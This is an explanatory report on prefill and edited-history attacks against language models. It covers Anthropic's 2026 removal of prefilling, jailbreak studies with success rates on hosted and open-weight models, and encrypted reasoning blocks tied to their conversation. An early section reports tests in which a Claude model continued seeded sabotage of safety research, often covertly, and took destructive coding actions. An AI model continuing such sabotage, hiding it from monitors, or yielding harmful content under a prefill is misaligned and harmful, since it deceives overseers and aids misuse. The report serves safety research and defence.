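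Before publication, Anthropic had Mythos Preview compare a draft of the assessment with the company's internal discussions. Its review listed prefill susceptibility among the regressions from earlier models. The review added that staff had expected some of the regressions as likely side effects of improvements elsewhere, but did not identify which ones. Prefill susceptibility may therefore be a side effect of some other change in training, though the system card does not establish this.

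### Continuing misconduct in the model's own voice

Testers can use an edited history to check whether a model misbehaves when nobody has asked it for anything harmful, which is different from failing to refuse a user. In the Microsoft study, the user wanted restricted content and invented an exchange to get it. A tester can instead write a history in which the model has already begun to misbehave on its own initiative, and see whether it continues.

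The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran this kind of experiment on a pre-release version of Mythos 5, and Anthropic published the Institute's conclusions in the system card. The Institute gave the models the role of an AI research agent working inside an AI company. The models started the work from the beginning in one set of tests, and in another they continued a record in which the agent had already taken steps to compromise AI safety research.

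Mythos 5 never compromised the research when it started from the beginning. When the history already contained sabotage, it actively continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, far more often than the three other Claude models did.

| Model | Continued the sabotage | Cases of continued sabotage in which the reasoning and the output did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, pre-release | 14% | 69% |
| Mythos Preview | 2% | 68% |
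| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1% | 15% |

The last column covers only histories that included written reasoning. The Institute treats a mismatch between a model's reasoning and its output as a sign of covert behaviour. For the three comparison models, the percentages come from a very small share of the runs, so the difference between 0% and 15% may mean little. If these percentages held for all the histories, Mythos 5 would have continued covertly in roughly 10% of cases and Mythos Preview in about 1%.

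Anthropic and the Institute differ in emphasis. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5 more readily continues misaligned actions that the history presents as its own, but does not find this "fully novel or actively dangerous". It does not extend that judgement to prefill attacks in general, reporting only that Mythos 5 is somewhat more vulnerable to them than other recent Claude models. The Institute calls the higher rate noteworthy but is unsure what it implies for real use.

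In the unprompted tests, the model did not begin the sabotage itself, which favours Anthropic's reading. A real conversation may also never contain the sort of record that the Institute wrote. But an agent that works for hours builds up a long history, and the Institute describes several ways misconduct could enter it. A small misstep could grow into a larger one, the agent might misread the user's wishes and keep going after they become clear, or one misbehaving copy of a model could pass its record to another. Anyone who combines several agents in one system has reason to take the 14% seriously, even though it does not measure how well jailbreaks work.

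The test was also limited to one kind of misconduct in a small range of scenarios. All the models could reliably tell the sabotage tests from real use when the Institute asked them to. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 1.3% of the continuation runs, but a model might recognise a test and behave differently without mentioning it.

Anthropic ran another continuation test using real histories instead of invented ones. It collected internal coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or altering a live database. It cut each session off just before the destructive action and let several models continue for up to eight actions. Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to do something destructive, and more likely than Opus 4.8.

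Mythos Preview resembled Mythos 5 in the coding test but was much closer to the Opus models in the Institute's test. Among other differences between the tests, the coding records stopped before the destructive act, while the Institute's records already contained sabotage. The ability to stop short of a bad act may be separate from the ability to abandon one already under way.

The choice of histories can also bias the coding test. In earlier experiments of this type, models were more likely to act destructively when they continued their own sessions than when they continued another model's. Anthropic attributes this to selection, since testers who pick sessions in which a certain model went wrong are picking situations in which that model tends to go wrong. To avoid biasing the comparison against any one model, the company used sessions from several Claude models and averaged the results.

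### Later Claude models

Susceptibility to edited histories has not fallen steadily with each release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported improvements over Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures but a minor regression in prefill susceptibility. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that Mythos 5.1 was slightly more susceptible to full-turn prefills than Claude Opus 5, but less susceptible than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Mythos 5.1 therefore reversed at least part of the regression in Mythos 5.

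The June and September scores are not directly comparable. For the later audit, Anthropic raised the number of investigations to about 4,100 per model, added scenarios, and replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 as the judge. Some investigators also inserted text into the model's hidden reasoning, which commercial users cannot do, so the scores may partly reflect attacks unavailable to those users.

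The September card also lists gaps in the audit that matter for long histories. Anthropic had limited coverage of very long tasks, where a model may go wrong only after many turns. It simulated compaction, the automatic shortening of a long conversation, because this can change how a model acts. It used real sessions sparingly, partly because a newer model would have written its turns differently from the model in the record. This mismatch affects every test with an edited history, since a model that behaves well may be responding to the unfamiliar style of the turns rather than the harm in them.

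Anthropic released a further upgrade on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Its system card, which Mowshowitz reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), again includes a behavioural audit and tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The September ranking predates these models.

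## The withdrawal of prefilling in 2026 and the models that still allow it

Since February 2026, Anthropic's new models have not let developers prefill, or write the start of, the current reply. A request that ends with an assistant message returns an error, though developers can still put invented assistant turns earlier in the conversation. Other providers kept the feature, and companies that release a model's weights cannot stop users from prefilling its replies. In the largest study so far, prefills overcame most refusals on nearly every recent open-weight model tested.

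### What developers used it for

In 2025, Anthropic promoted prefilling as an advantage of Claude. Its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling for skipping introductory phrases, enforcing formats such as JSON, and keeping a character consistent in role-play. A developer who wanted the planets as a JSON list could start the reply with an opening square bracket, and the model would continue with the first planet instead of writing an introduction such as "Here is your list".

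Developers could also use prefilling to finish a reply that had stopped too early. If a model reached its length limit halfway through a soup recipe, the developer could send that half back as the start of the reply, and the model would continue from the last word.

Even before the withdrawal, Anthropic did not offer prefilling with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons at length before it answers.

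### Results on hosted models in 2025

*Prefill-Based Jailbreak* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested six hosted models that accepted prefills, using 520 harmful requests from AdvBench. One version of the attack used the same stock prefill for every request. In the other, a second model rewrote the prefill after each failure until a judge model counted a success or the attempts ran out.

The researchers also ran two controls. In one, they used the user's message to ask for a particular opening instead of prefilling it. In the other, they prefilled an opening unrelated to the request. The table gives the share of requests that the judge model counted as successes.

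| Model | Opening only requested | Unrelated prefill | Stock prefill | Rewritten prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.2% | 7.9% | 91.0% | 99.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.6% | 4.4% | 57.1% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.4% | 6.2% | 48.7% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0.2% | 1.9% | 36.5% | 85.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.8% | 3.5% | 12.1% | 22.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.4% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 12.2% |

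The first column is the most informative control. Asking a model to begin its reply with certain words had almost no effect, while putting such words in its turn often worked. The last column overstates the benefit of rewriting the prefill, because the rewritten version had several tries at each request and the stock prefill did not.

The two Claude models resisted far better than the others, though perhaps not only because of their training. With the rewritten prefills, their replies often broke off after a few words, so Li and colleagues suspected that a separate filter was stopping them. Prefilling also made other attacks on Claude much more effective. ReNeLLM, a method that rewords a request and places it in an invented scenario, succeeded on 63.7% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet when used alone and on 85.8% when combined with a rewritten prefill. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate rose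 from 37.7% to 76.9%.

The company that withdrew prefilling a year later was therefore the one whose models had coped with it best in this test.

### The change of February 2026

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* announced Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, and stated that it did not support prefilled assistant messages. Sonnet 4.6 followed twelve days later with the same restriction. Haiku, Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, kept the feature longest. In October, the release notes warned that prefill code written for Haiku 4.5 could return an error on the new Haiku 5.5.

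In *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic explains that models are now intelligent enough, and follow instructions well enough, that most tasks developers used prefilling for no longer require it. Anthropic has not given a safety reason for the change. The system card for Opus 4.6 mentions it in the account of the behavioural audit but does not explain it. The entry on prefilling in the Sonnet 5 migration guide covers only the error and the alternatives.

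The stated reason explains why developers could manage without prefilling, but not why Anthropic had to block it instead of leaving a little-used feature in place. Safety is an obvious possible reason. In the same system card, Anthropic treats a model's behavior under a prefill as no longer an opportunity for real misuse. The company evidently knew that the change had a safety benefit, but this doesn't show that it made the change for that reason.

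Anthropic may also have withdrawn prefilling because it conflicts with reasoning. Prefilling had never worked with extended thinking, and with Opus 4.6 Anthropic began to recommend a mode in which the model decides when to reason. If the developer has already written the start of the answer, the model has no obvious place to reason before it.

Anthropic withdrew other low-level controls in the same year. Its models from Opus 4.7 onwards reject any change to the temperature. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the API version of October 2026 removed the setting, and advises guiding the model through prompts instead. The newest models also no longer support forced tool calls. A general move from mechanical controls to written instructions would explain these changes at least as well as a response to jailbreaks would.

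### Replacements and what they change

Anthropic suggests a different substitute for each former use.

| Former use of a prefill | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|
| Fixing a format such as JSON | A plain request for the format, with retries, or structured outputs |
| Sorting items into categories | Structured outputs, or a tool that accepts only the permitted labels |
| Skipping introductory phrases | An instruction in the system message; the program can delete any phrase that slips through |
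| Avoiding unnecessary refusals | A clearly worded request |
| Continuing an interrupted reply | A user message that quotes the end of the reply and asks the model to go on |
| Refreshing the context in a long conversation | Reminders in the user's turn, or material supplied through tools |

Structured outputs enforce a format more strictly than a prefill does. They have also been used to bypass refusals on other companies' models, so replacing prefilling with them does not remove every risk of letting users control the output.

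The replacement for prefilling continues interrupted replies less exactly. The model begins a new turn instead of finishing the old sentence, so it may repeat a few words or change style where the two parts meet. The new turn also gives the model another chance to refuse, which is inconvenient for a user who only wants the rest of a soup recipe but improves safety.

Some developers used prefilling to get past unnecessary refusals, and Anthropic's response is that Claude now judges better when to refuse. The company could hardly have kept prefilling for this use alone, because a prefill gets past a mistaken refusal in the same way as a correct one, and the API cannot distinguish the two.

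### Programs that broke

The withdrawal affected developers who used prefilling deliberately and others who apparently did not know that they were using it. ProAndMax, who used it deliberately, complained in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change* that Anthropic had allowed no deprecation period. Existing programs kept working because the older models still accepted prefills, but a developer with prefills scattered through a large program had to find and rewrite them all before moving to the new model.

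ProAndMax published a small program that automatically intercepts the prefill and turns it into an instruction, in the system message, to start with those words. Results from Li and colleagues suggest that this workaround should restore much of the ordinary use of prefilling without restoring the bypass, since asking the model for a particular opening succeeded on at most 1.2% of harmful requests. However, they put the instruction in the user's message and did not test the Claude 4.6 models.

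Some programs used prefilling by accident because they let a conversation end on an assistant message. An agent working through a long task may add its own half-finished message to the conversation, then send the conversation back for the next step. Older Claude models treated that message as a prefill and continued it. Newer ones return an error that the conversation "must end with a user message".

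Users of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, got this error with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Bug*, one user described sessions that ran normally for several minutes and then crashed, using 130 paid credits and producing nothing. Another reported losing 500 credits. The first user suspected that Antigravity was building the message history wrongly. The wording of the error is consistent with this, but Google did not confirm it in the thread. A log in a second thread, *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, shows the same error on June 20, more than four months after the model's release. A user of the forum software Discourse asked about the error in *Discourse AI*, after its chatbot had worked well with Claude 4.5.

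Agno, a framework for building agents, fixed the problem centrally in April. According to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), the software now adds a user message when a conversation ends with an assistant message and the model does not support prefilling. The request then succeeds, but the prefill becomes an edited history, so the model writes a new reply instead of continuing the assistant message.

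### Who still accepted prefills

Anthropic left prefilling on for Claude 4.5 and earlier models, but it is retiring those models. It retired Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, and will retire Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027. As of early December, it had not announced a date for Haiku 4.5. Because Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, Haiku 4.5 should remain available until at least February 2027. These dates apply to the platforms that Anthropic operates. Amazon and Google set their own dates for the Claude models they host, so prefilling may remain available a little longer there.

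*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly of hidden reasoning, reports that every Gemini model tested still accepted a prefill of the visible reply in July 2026, as did Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. This does not show that the newer Gemini models answer harmful requests as readily under a prefill as Gemini 2.0 did in 2025.

DeepSeek has offered prefilling as "chat prefix completion", which the company's guide, cited by Li and colleagues, described as a beta in March 2025. Mistral and Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, have documented similar modes. All three companies also release open-weight models, so they would gain less than Anthropic by removing prefilling from their hosted services, because users could download the weights and prefill responses themselves.

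The evidence on OpenAI's models comes from outside researchers. Li and colleagues state that its models after GPT-3.5 Turbo, including GPT-4o, do not support prefilling, and Panfilov and colleagues list no GPT model among those that accepted a prefill of the visible reply. Anyone who runs OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models can still prefill them.

| Provider | Prefilling on hosted models | Latest evidence |
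|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Only Claude 4.5 and earlier | Anthropic and Anthropic, late 2026 |
| Google | All Gemini models tested | Panfilov and colleagues, July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Yes, as a beta feature | Li and colleagues, 2025 |
| OpenAI | Not after GPT-3.5 Turbo | Li and colleagues, 2025 |

### Fifty open-weight models

In the same month that Anthropic withdrew prefilling, researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, measured its effect on open-weight models, where nobody can disable it. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 50 models from six providers. Its main test set, ClearHarm, has 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

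The researchers compared 23 strategies for writing the opening and prepared five variants of each for every request, which makes 115 prefills per request and 20,585 replies per model. None of the strategies was specific to a particular model. For 20 of them, a freely available model from which someone had already removed the refusals wrote the openings. Simple text-processing programs produced the openings for the other three.

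Two judge models rated each reply. A version of gpt-oss built for safety checks scored how far the reply would help with the harmful aim, from 0 to 5, and Qwen3Guard labelled the reply harmful or not. In the main results, a reply counted as a success only if it scored at least 4 and Qwen3Guard labelled it harmful. The judges did not receive the prefill, so an agreeable opening could not by itself lead to a harmful rating.

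Struppek and colleagues calculated two success rates for n requests. A strategy succeeds on a request if any of its five variants does.

ASR(best) = (number of requests on which the most successful single strategy succeeds) / n

ASR(any) = (number of requests on which at least one strategy succeeds) / n

Suppose one strategy worked on the first two of three requests and another worked on the last two. The best single strategy would score 67%, and the two together would score 100%.

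Both rates rise with repeated tries, so the researchers built a baseline with the same number of tries. They sent each request 115 times without a prefill and divided the replies into 23 groups of five. This avoids the unequal comparisons that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise.

Without a prefill, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests, and most of the Llama 3 and 4 models also did badly. Prefilling could therefore add only a little to their rates. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused most reliably without a prefill, so their results are better evidence of what a prefill does.

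The best single strategy had a success rate of 74% on GLM-4.7 and over 90% on Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. All the strategies together came close to 100% on nearly every model. The exception was Qwen3-Next Thinking, the reasoning version, where the best single strategy reached about 32% and all of them together reached 75%. A prefill written for that model raised the 32% to 54.8%, and a further variant reached 83.8%.

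Simple prefills did much worse than elaborate ones. Across six recent models, a stock phrase of agreement succeeded on only 19.6% of requests on average. Agreement that named the subject of the request succeeded on 47.1%, and the best strategy succeeded on 73.7%. In Kwon's experiments on small, older models, three words of agreement had removed nearly all refusals. The figures are not directly comparable, because Kwon counted responses that didn't refuse, whether or not they were harmful. Still, developers do seem to have made progress against the simplest prefills.

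### Model size and reasoning

In most of the model families that Struppek and colleagues tested at several sizes, larger models were about as vulnerable as smaller ones. In one family, the Qwen3-2507 reasoning models, the larger models were more vulnerable. The researchers conclude that training matters more than the number of parameters.

This comparison counts an attack as successful if any of 115 tries works, which may hide some differences between models. If one model gave way to 5% of prefills and another to 20%, and each try were independent, the first would give way at least once in 115 tries 99.7% of the time and the second practically always, so both would appear at the top of the chart. The study shows that size does not protect a model from a persistent attacker. It provides much less evidence about whether a larger model resists a single prefill better, as the two largest models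 in Kwon's study did.

On reasoning models, Struppek and colleagues usually placed the prefill at the start of the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models then tended to put the harmful content in the reasoning, often followed by a refusal in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successes, which is reasonable for open-weight models because users can read the reasoning and the harmful passages were usually well organised. A hosted service that hides the reasoning might show the user only the refusal.

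By contrast, prefilled reasoning worked on only 25% of requests to gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, even with all the strategies together, because the model usually generated a statement that the request was forbidden and then refused. When the researchers made both models skip their reasoning and prefilled the final answer, the rate rose to at least 99% on each. Much of the models' resistance evidently came from the reasoning stage.

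### The quality of the answers

An attack that makes a model comply may also make it less competent. To check this, Struppek and colleagues added prefills to harmless questions from MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions). They had the resources to test only three models.

Without a prefill, gpt-oss-120b solved 96.2% of the mathematics problems. Nearly every strategy that made it skip its reasoning lowered that figure, by 10 to 54 percentage points. The average loss on the science questions was smaller, at 14.8 points. A prefill written for gpt-oss that kept the reasoning stage lowered its scores by only 4.8 points in mathematics and 4.1 in science, and still succeeded on 92.2% of the harmful requests. The two Qwen3-Next models lost little or nothing in mathematics under most strategies and largely kept their science scores.

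The researchers argue that losing reasoning matters little for requests that need only factual knowledge, which make up most of their test set. They did not test specialised technical requests, where losing it might matter more. They also did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, but they expect that most were, because the same models are usually accurate on ordinary questions. That inference is weaker for gpt-oss without its reasoning, which their tests show is less accurate.

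They also compared prefilled models with "uncensored" versions, which people make by altering an open-weight model's parameters to remove its refusals. The uncensored versions succeeded on 78.2% to 98.3% of the requests, about as many as all the prefills combined. GPT-5.2 compared pairs of harmful answers for clarity, completeness and depth. It chose the prefilled gpt-oss-120b's answer over the uncensored version's in 86.9% of cases, but for the Qwen3-Next models it chose the uncensored version's answer in 85.8% and 92.2% of cases.

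Prefilling therefore lets the user of an open-weight model do little that they couldn't do by changing the parameters, but it takes only a few lines of code and leaves the model unchanged. If a developer trained a model to resist every prefill, people could still bypass its refusals by changing the parameters.

### Why only a hosted provider can withdraw it

Anthropic enforces its restriction in the API. If the last message in a request is from the assistant, the API rejects the request before the model runs. The model can still continue a prefill. Anthropic's testers have kept prefilling Opus 4.6, which they could not do if the company had trained the ability away.

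The developer of an open-weight model cannot enforce a ban on prefilling. It could publish official software that rejects prefills, but users could delete the check or run different software. Someone who stole a hosted model's parameters could avoid the provider's check in the same way.

The withdrawal prevents people with ordinary access to a new Claude model from repeating the 2025 attacks on it, but it does not show how the model would have responded to them.

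### What outside evaluators lose

Anthropic kept prefilling for its automated behavioural audit. The Opus 4.6 system card says prefilling can provide "some modest additional value" in drawing out the model's descriptions of itself. Anthropic instructed the AI investigator to rely less on prefills than before and more on complete invented turns. It also told the scoring model that behaviour under a prefill offers no opportunity for real misuse, and so should not count towards many of the scores. The card reports that Opus 4.6 was slightly less susceptible to invented turns than Opus 4.5, but gives no figure for prefills.

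This is sensible as an estimate of what users can do with the model, since a prefill can't cause harm if no customer can send it. But prefilling also tests how far a model's refusals depend on its opening words, and outsiders can no longer run that test on new Claude models. In 2025, 4.0% of stock prefills succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the figure for its current models is lower or higher, or compare them with the open-weight models in the FAR.AI study.

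Earlier work is also becoming harder to repeat. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues measured refusals under long prefills on Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic retired in June 2026. Wang and colleagues studied how Claude Opus 4.5 reacts to openings it did not write, and that model will be retired within weeks. Anthropic lists the loss of models for comparative research as a drawback of retirement, and researchers can ask it for continued access to some retired models through a dedicated programme. That may let them repeat the old experiments, but it does not let them run the same experiments on newer models.

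Anthropic's estimate of "modest" value may be right for Anthropic, whose staff can inspect the model's internal states and train special versions of it. An outside evaluator with only the public API has fewer alternatives and so probably loses more. Anthropic could make up for this by allowing prefills only for evaluators it trusts. Its own audit shows that it can allow them for one user of a model while refusing them to the rest.

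## Tying hidden reasoning to its conversation, from August 2026

Many newer models reason at length before they reply, and their providers do not want customers to read that reasoning. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore encrypt it before sending it to the customer, and expect it back with the next request. For API accounts opened on or after August 31, 2026, Anthropic began to check whether the conversation before the reasoning had changed. Anthropic did this to stop others from training models on Claude's reasoning, and the check does little to protect refusals.

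### Why customers store reasoning they cannot read

With a stateless API, a model loses its reasoning from earlier turns unless someone stores it. To avoid storing it themselves, providers return the reasoning as an encrypted block, which Anthropic calls a thinking block and Google calls a thought signature. The developer's program sends the block back with the rest of the conversation. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in the forum thread *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API (cookbook)*, its feature is also meant to carry reasoning across turns when OpenAI does not store the conversation.

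Encryption keeps the reasoning confidential by turning a note such as "the guests are vegetarian, so avoid the ham" into a string that only the holder of a secret key can read. Providers encrypt the reasoning because it is valuable to competitors and may contain sensitive or harmful material that the reply leaves out.

An authentication tag protects the block against changes, much like the codes that Russinovich and Salem proposed for visible replies. The provider computes it from the encrypted reasoning c and a secret key k:

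t = M(k, c)

If the customer alters c, the tag no longer matches. The customer cannot compute a new tag without the key, and so cannot pass off their own text as the model's reasoning.

### A genuine block in the wrong conversation

The formula includes nothing about the conversation, so a block copied intact from one conversation into an unrelated one still passes as genuine. Signing each reply separately has the same loophole.

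In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Green (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic rejected every altered block of encrypted reasoning but accepted unaltered ones out of order, in other sessions and in other accounts. Green inferred that each company probably used a single key for all its customers, and recommended that blocks work only in the session and account they came from. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the report, and Green's test programs reached it too late. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning to its developer documentation.

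In August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues showed that people could reuse such blocks across sessions, users and models at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They had informed the companies before publishing, and all three acknowledged the report. The researchers could then no longer repeat their results. They attribute this to changes by the providers but do not describe those changes.

### The proposed remedies

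As with visible conversations, the most thorough fix is to keep the reasoning on the provider's servers. The customer would get only a random identifier and have no block to move to another conversation, but the provider would then have to store every customer's reasoning.

The alternative is to make the tag cover the context as well:

t = M(k, c, d)

The tag also protects d, the associated data, which is not part of the encrypted reasoning. If d contains the customer's account number, the provider can compare it with the account that sent the request and reject a mismatch. Panfilov and colleagues call this the simplest and cheapest fix, because it needs no stored record.

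Tying a block to its conversation is harder, because developers legitimately shorten conversations, branch them and move them to cheaper models. The researchers thought that tying each block to the complete earlier transcript would break all three uses. They proposed a chain instead, in which each block depends on the account, the session and the block just before it. Leaving out some random values that they add for security, the associated data for block n + 1 is

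dₙ₊₁ = H(account, session, H(rₙ))

where rₙ is the reasoning in block n and H is a hash function, which reduces a text of any length to a short fingerprint. A single block copied elsewhere would fail, because its predecessor would be missing.

Shortening a conversation breaks this chain, as it would a chain of signed replies. Panfilov and colleagues would therefore accept a weaker guarantee, that the surviving blocks are still in their original order, which the provider could verify by keeping a few fingerprints. They also list a stricter property, that the provider should never accept the same block twice. Taken literally, this would break ordinary stateless conversations, because the program resends every earlier block with each request.

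The chain would not stop someone who reused an entire conversation in order, though it would make large-scale copying much more expensive. It also would not protect blocks people had already published in shared transcripts. For those, the researchers recommend retiring the old keys, which would also stop customers from resuming old conversations. They suggest a transition period in which customers could prove a conversation was theirs and have its blocks reissued.

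Even with a tag, encryption cannot stop the model from revealing its earlier reasoning, because the model has to read that reasoning to use it. The reasoning's secrecy therefore depends on how the model is trained. Panfilov and colleagues also recommend training models not to disclose it. A provider could avoid the problem by deleting the reasoning after each turn, but the model could not then build on it.

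### How preserved thinking works

Anthropic chose the strict version. Its API ties each thinking block to the system prompt, the list of tools and every earlier message, according to its developer documentation (titled *Preserved thinking*, like the customer notice that announced the change). When a request contains thinking blocks from earlier turns, the API compares what now comes before each block with what came before it when the model wrote it. Anthropic calls this the prefix check.

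If everything matches, the model can use its earlier reasoning, but if anything differs, the API by default rejects the whole request with an error. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, the error usually names what changed, such as the system prompt or the first message that differs. Resending the same request does not help.

The developer can restore the original text or remove the affected blocks from the request. A beta setting makes the API drop them automatically. The request then succeeds, the model answers without seeing the dropped blocks, and the response lists them. The setting does not apply to a block that is itself damaged, because its tag no longer matches in any conversation.

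Suppose a user asks for a dinner menu for six. The model produces reasoning block A and suggests lasagne. The user then asks for a shopping list, and the model produces reasoning block B and a list. Before the user's third message, the developer's program makes one of the following changes.

| Change | Block A | Block B |
|---|---|---|
| None | Valid | Valid |
| Rewords the request for a shopping list | Valid | Fails |
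| Changes "six" to "eight" in the first message | Fails | Fails |
| Rewrites the system prompt | Fails | Fails |

After the change from six guests to eight, the API returns an error unless the developer has chosen to drop failing blocks. If it drops them, the model receives a request for eight guests, a menu, a shopping list for six and no record of how it chose the quantities. It may have to work them out again, so dropping blocks can increase the number of tokens the developer pays for. If the user had instead written "There will be eight of us" in a new message, both blocks would have stayed valid.

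The same rule allows branching, despite the researchers' concern. If a user goes back to the menu and asks for wine suggestions instead of a shopping list, nothing before block A has changed, so block A still passes. But shortening a conversation conflicts with the check because it removes or replaces text that later blocks depend on.

### Limits by model and account

Anthropic introduced the check in stages. The dividing line for older models is the start of August 31, 2026, in Coordinated Universal Time.

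| Model | Accounts subject to the prefix check | Are blocks also tied to the account? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | All | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Opened on or after August 31 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 | Opened on or after August 31 | No |

If two companies each edit the number of guests in a conversation with Fable 5.1, the one that opened its account on August 20 can still send the thinking blocks, but the one that opened its account on September 5 gets an error. With Fable 5.2, both get the error. A company with an older account can opt in to the check by specifying in a request what the API should do about a mismatch.

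Anthropic began with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there. This avoided suddenly breaking established customers' programs, but it left older accounts unchecked on the earlier models. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, it applied the check to older accounts on those models too.

If the account doesn't match, the API drops the block without an error and continues the request, which is a milder result than for an edited message. Accounts under the same parent organisation count as linked and can read each other's blocks. Anthropic says the restriction is meant to keep a leaked transcript from exposing the private information in its reasoning, and to stop banned users from carrying their collected transcripts to new accounts.

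Blocks also work only with certain models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read each other's blocks and, on some platforms, those of several other Claude models, but no other model can read theirs. If a conversation moves from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5, the API drops Fable's reasoning for that request and does not charge for it. If the conversation returns to Fable 5.2 and the program has kept the blocks, the model can read them again.

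### Distillation as the reason

Distillation means training one model on the output of another. Companies can legitimately use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models, but Anthropic's terms prohibit using Claude's output for distillation without authorisation. Reasoning is especially useful training material because it contains the steps that led to an answer as well as the answer. A model trained only on "391" learns less about multiplying 17 by 23 than one also trained on the step "340 plus 51".

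In its customer notice, *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic says the change is meant to protect against distillation. It describes editing earlier turns as a common technique in campaigns to extract Claude's capabilities, and says some of these campaigns use thousands of fake accounts. It adds that a model trained by distillation can gain capabilities without the safeguards against misuse, for instance in cyberattacks or weapons development.

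This safety argument concerns what other companies' models might do, not whether Claude refuses a request. It also coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest in keeping competitors from copying its models, and the notice includes no figures on how much the check reduces distillation. The design does fit the stated purpose. The check lets an edited conversation through once the reasoning is removed, which makes sense if the aim is to keep the reasoning from being used for distillation, but there would be little reason to allow it if the aim were to protect refusals.

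Other restrictions serve the same aim. Anthropic lists attempts to extract even the summarised reasoning of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 among the requests its safeguards cover. The API also does not pass a blocked Fable 5.2 request to another Claude model if the classifier identified an attempt to extract reasoning.

Panfilov and colleagues are less sure that providers should hide reasoning at all. They accept that a model may benefit from considering harmful information without revealing it. But users cannot check an encrypted block for private data, and the researchers found that the summaries some APIs provide did not always reflect the actual reasoning. For safety alone, they think it would be better to let users read the full reasoning, because many more people could then look for signs of trouble. They suggest, as one compromise, that providers stop encrypting a model's reasoning once the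 model is no longer near the frontier.

### What the check does for refusals

The prefix check controls whether the model may read a thinking block, but it does not verify who wrote the visible messages. Fabricated assistant turns therefore remain possible. The API accepts an edited conversation once the failing blocks are gone, and a conversation invented from the beginning has no thinking blocks to check. Anthropic also lets a developer have another company's model answer one turn and add the answer to the conversation without invalidating Claude's earlier reasoning.

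The check does prevent the model from receiving an edited history together with genuine reasoning from before the edit. Suppose a user says she is a pharmacist, and the model reasons that it can therefore discuss dosages in detail. If the developer's program later deletes her message, the model no longer receives that reasoning and has to judge the next question from the remaining conversation.

Losing the earlier reasoning could make refusals more likely if it contained a justification for helping, as in the pharmacist's case, or less likely if it contained a decision to be careful. Anthropic's documentation on preserved thinking does not give refusal rates with and without the earlier blocks, so the size and direction of the effect are unknown.

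The authentication tag probably matters more for refusals than the prefix check does. It prevents customers of a hosted service from prefilling the reasoning, as Struppek and colleagues did with open-weight models. Encryption also helps, by hiding any harmful reasoning behind a refusal. Both protections were in place before August 2026, and the new checks make them harder to get around.

### Costs to developers and Anthropic's alternatives

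People who use Claude through Anthropic's own products, such as its chat service and coding tool, don't need to change anything, because those products manage the thinking blocks themselves. The extra work falls on developers whose programs assemble the conversation. Anthropic thinks the most common problem is compaction by the developer's own program, after which the recent thinking blocks fail because they follow a summary instead of the original messages.

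Some programs change the conversation in less obvious ways. They may insert a reminder before each reply and remove it afterwards, put the current time in the system prompt, or get their list of tools from an outside server. If the server adds a tool between two requests to Fable 5.2, the API treats this as an edit, even though the developer's own code changed nothing.

Anthropic's general advice is to add to a conversation and never rewrite it. It offers a replacement for most of the common edits.

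| What the program used to do | Anthropic's alternative |
|---|---|
| Summarise old turns itself | Compaction on Anthropic's servers, which can keep recent turns word for word |
| Change the system prompt partway through | A new system message at the current point in the conversation |
| Add or remove tools in the list | A separate tool change that leaves earlier turns alone |
| Keep going despite a mismatch | Dropping the affected blocks, as a temporary measure |

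Several of these features are in beta, and not all of them are available on every cloud platform that sells Claude. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, also recommends temporary system messages instead of reminders that a program inserts at every turn.

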